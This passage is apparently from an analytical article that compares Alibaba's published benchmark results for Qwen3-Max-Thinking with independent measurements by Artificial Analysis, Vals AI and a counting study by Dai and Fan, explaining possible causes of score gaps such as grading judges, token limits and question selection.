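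Press coverage narrowed the selection further. VentureBeat focused on HLE with tools, where the final version came first, but it came fourth of five on HLE without tools. The article also presents the Arena-Hard v2 score as evidence of coding ability, although Alibaba lists that test under instruction following and alignment. On the two coding tests, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, the model came third and fourth.

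### Why Alibaba's HLE score is higher than Artificial Analysis's

Alibaba reports 30.2% on HLE without tools, and Artificial Analysis measured 26%. On 2,158 questions, the difference is about 90 correct answers, more than ordinary variation between runs would explain.

The choice of questions can't explain the gap, even though Artificial Analysis uses only those without images. If Alibaba had used all 2,500, a score of 30.2% would mean 755 right answers. The model got about 561 of the text questions right in the independent test, so it would have needed another 194 from the 342 questions with images, or 57%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't read images, so including those questions would almost certainly have lowered its score.

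The grading may differ. HLE answers can be names, formulas or short phrases, so a language model checks whether they match the official ones. Artificial Analysis used GPT-4o for this until August 2026. A stricter or more lenient judge could change the result on many borderline answers. The prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum output length can also affect the score.

DeepSeek V3.2 shows a similar gap, with 25.1% in Alibaba's table and 22% in the independent test. This makes it less likely that Alibaba inflated its own model's result. In both sources, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores four or five points higher than DeepSeek, so the method affected the scores much more than the lead. On IFBench, Alibaba's 70.9% nearly matches the independent 71%.

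The scores date from early 2026. By November of that year, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% on HLE with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had ranked first in Alibaba's table with 49.8%.

### Other independent tests

Vals AI also tested the final version, but its *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (4 February 2026) compares it with Qwen3-Max-Instruct instead of the Thinking preview. The final version came second to Kimi K2.5 on CorpFin, a finance test, and improved by 10% on Finance Agent. It did worse than Qwen3-Max-Instruct on two coding tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

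That contradicts Alibaba's own results on SWE-bench Verified, which rose from 69.6 for Qwen3-Max-Instruct to 75.3 for the final version. Vals AI attributes the differences between the two models to the new reasoning mode. Vals AI's settings may also have contributed. It allowed the final version 32,000 output tokens, while its *Qwen 3 Max* (2025) lists a limit of 65,536 for the September model. If the lower limit included reasoning, it could have cut off the model on long tasks. But Alibaba's service limits reasoning and answers separately, so the setting may have limited only the answer.

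Vals AI also found the final version expensive on long tasks with tools. Such tasks repeatedly send the model much of the same text, and a provider can charge less for text it has already processed and stored. This caching worked less well for the final version than for its predecessor, which raised the effective price per token.

A much narrower test found no meaningful difference between the two versions. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in sequences such as "a, a, a, a, a" and reply with the exact number. They lengthened the sequence one item at a time and defined a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates sequences it usually counts correctly from those it usually gets wrong.

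| Model name in the test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| `qwen3-max` | 60 | 60 |
| `qwen3-max-thinking` | 55 | 55 |

The median for all models was 50, and the best reached 627. The five-item gap between the two Qwen entries doesn't show that the newer model counts worse, because scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. The entries may even refer to the same model. Qwen3-Max-Instruct had no thinking mode, but Dai and Fan list `qwen3-max` with reasoning both on and off. By February, Alibaba had moved that name to the final version on some access points.

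Reasoning didn't help most other models either. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They argue that written notes help only when the model can connect them to a particular place in the text. In a long row of identical letters, the note "30 so far" doesn't show where the thirtieth letter is. Reasoning did improve the results of 12 out of 13 models on a task of tracking objects as they swap places, where each step is distinct.

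Dai and Fan chose counting because they suspect it reflects the ability to keep track of something that changes at every step, which long tasks require. They don't claim to have shown this. Counting capacity correlated only weakly with HLE scores (0.24), so a model could double its HLE score, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did, without getting better at counting.
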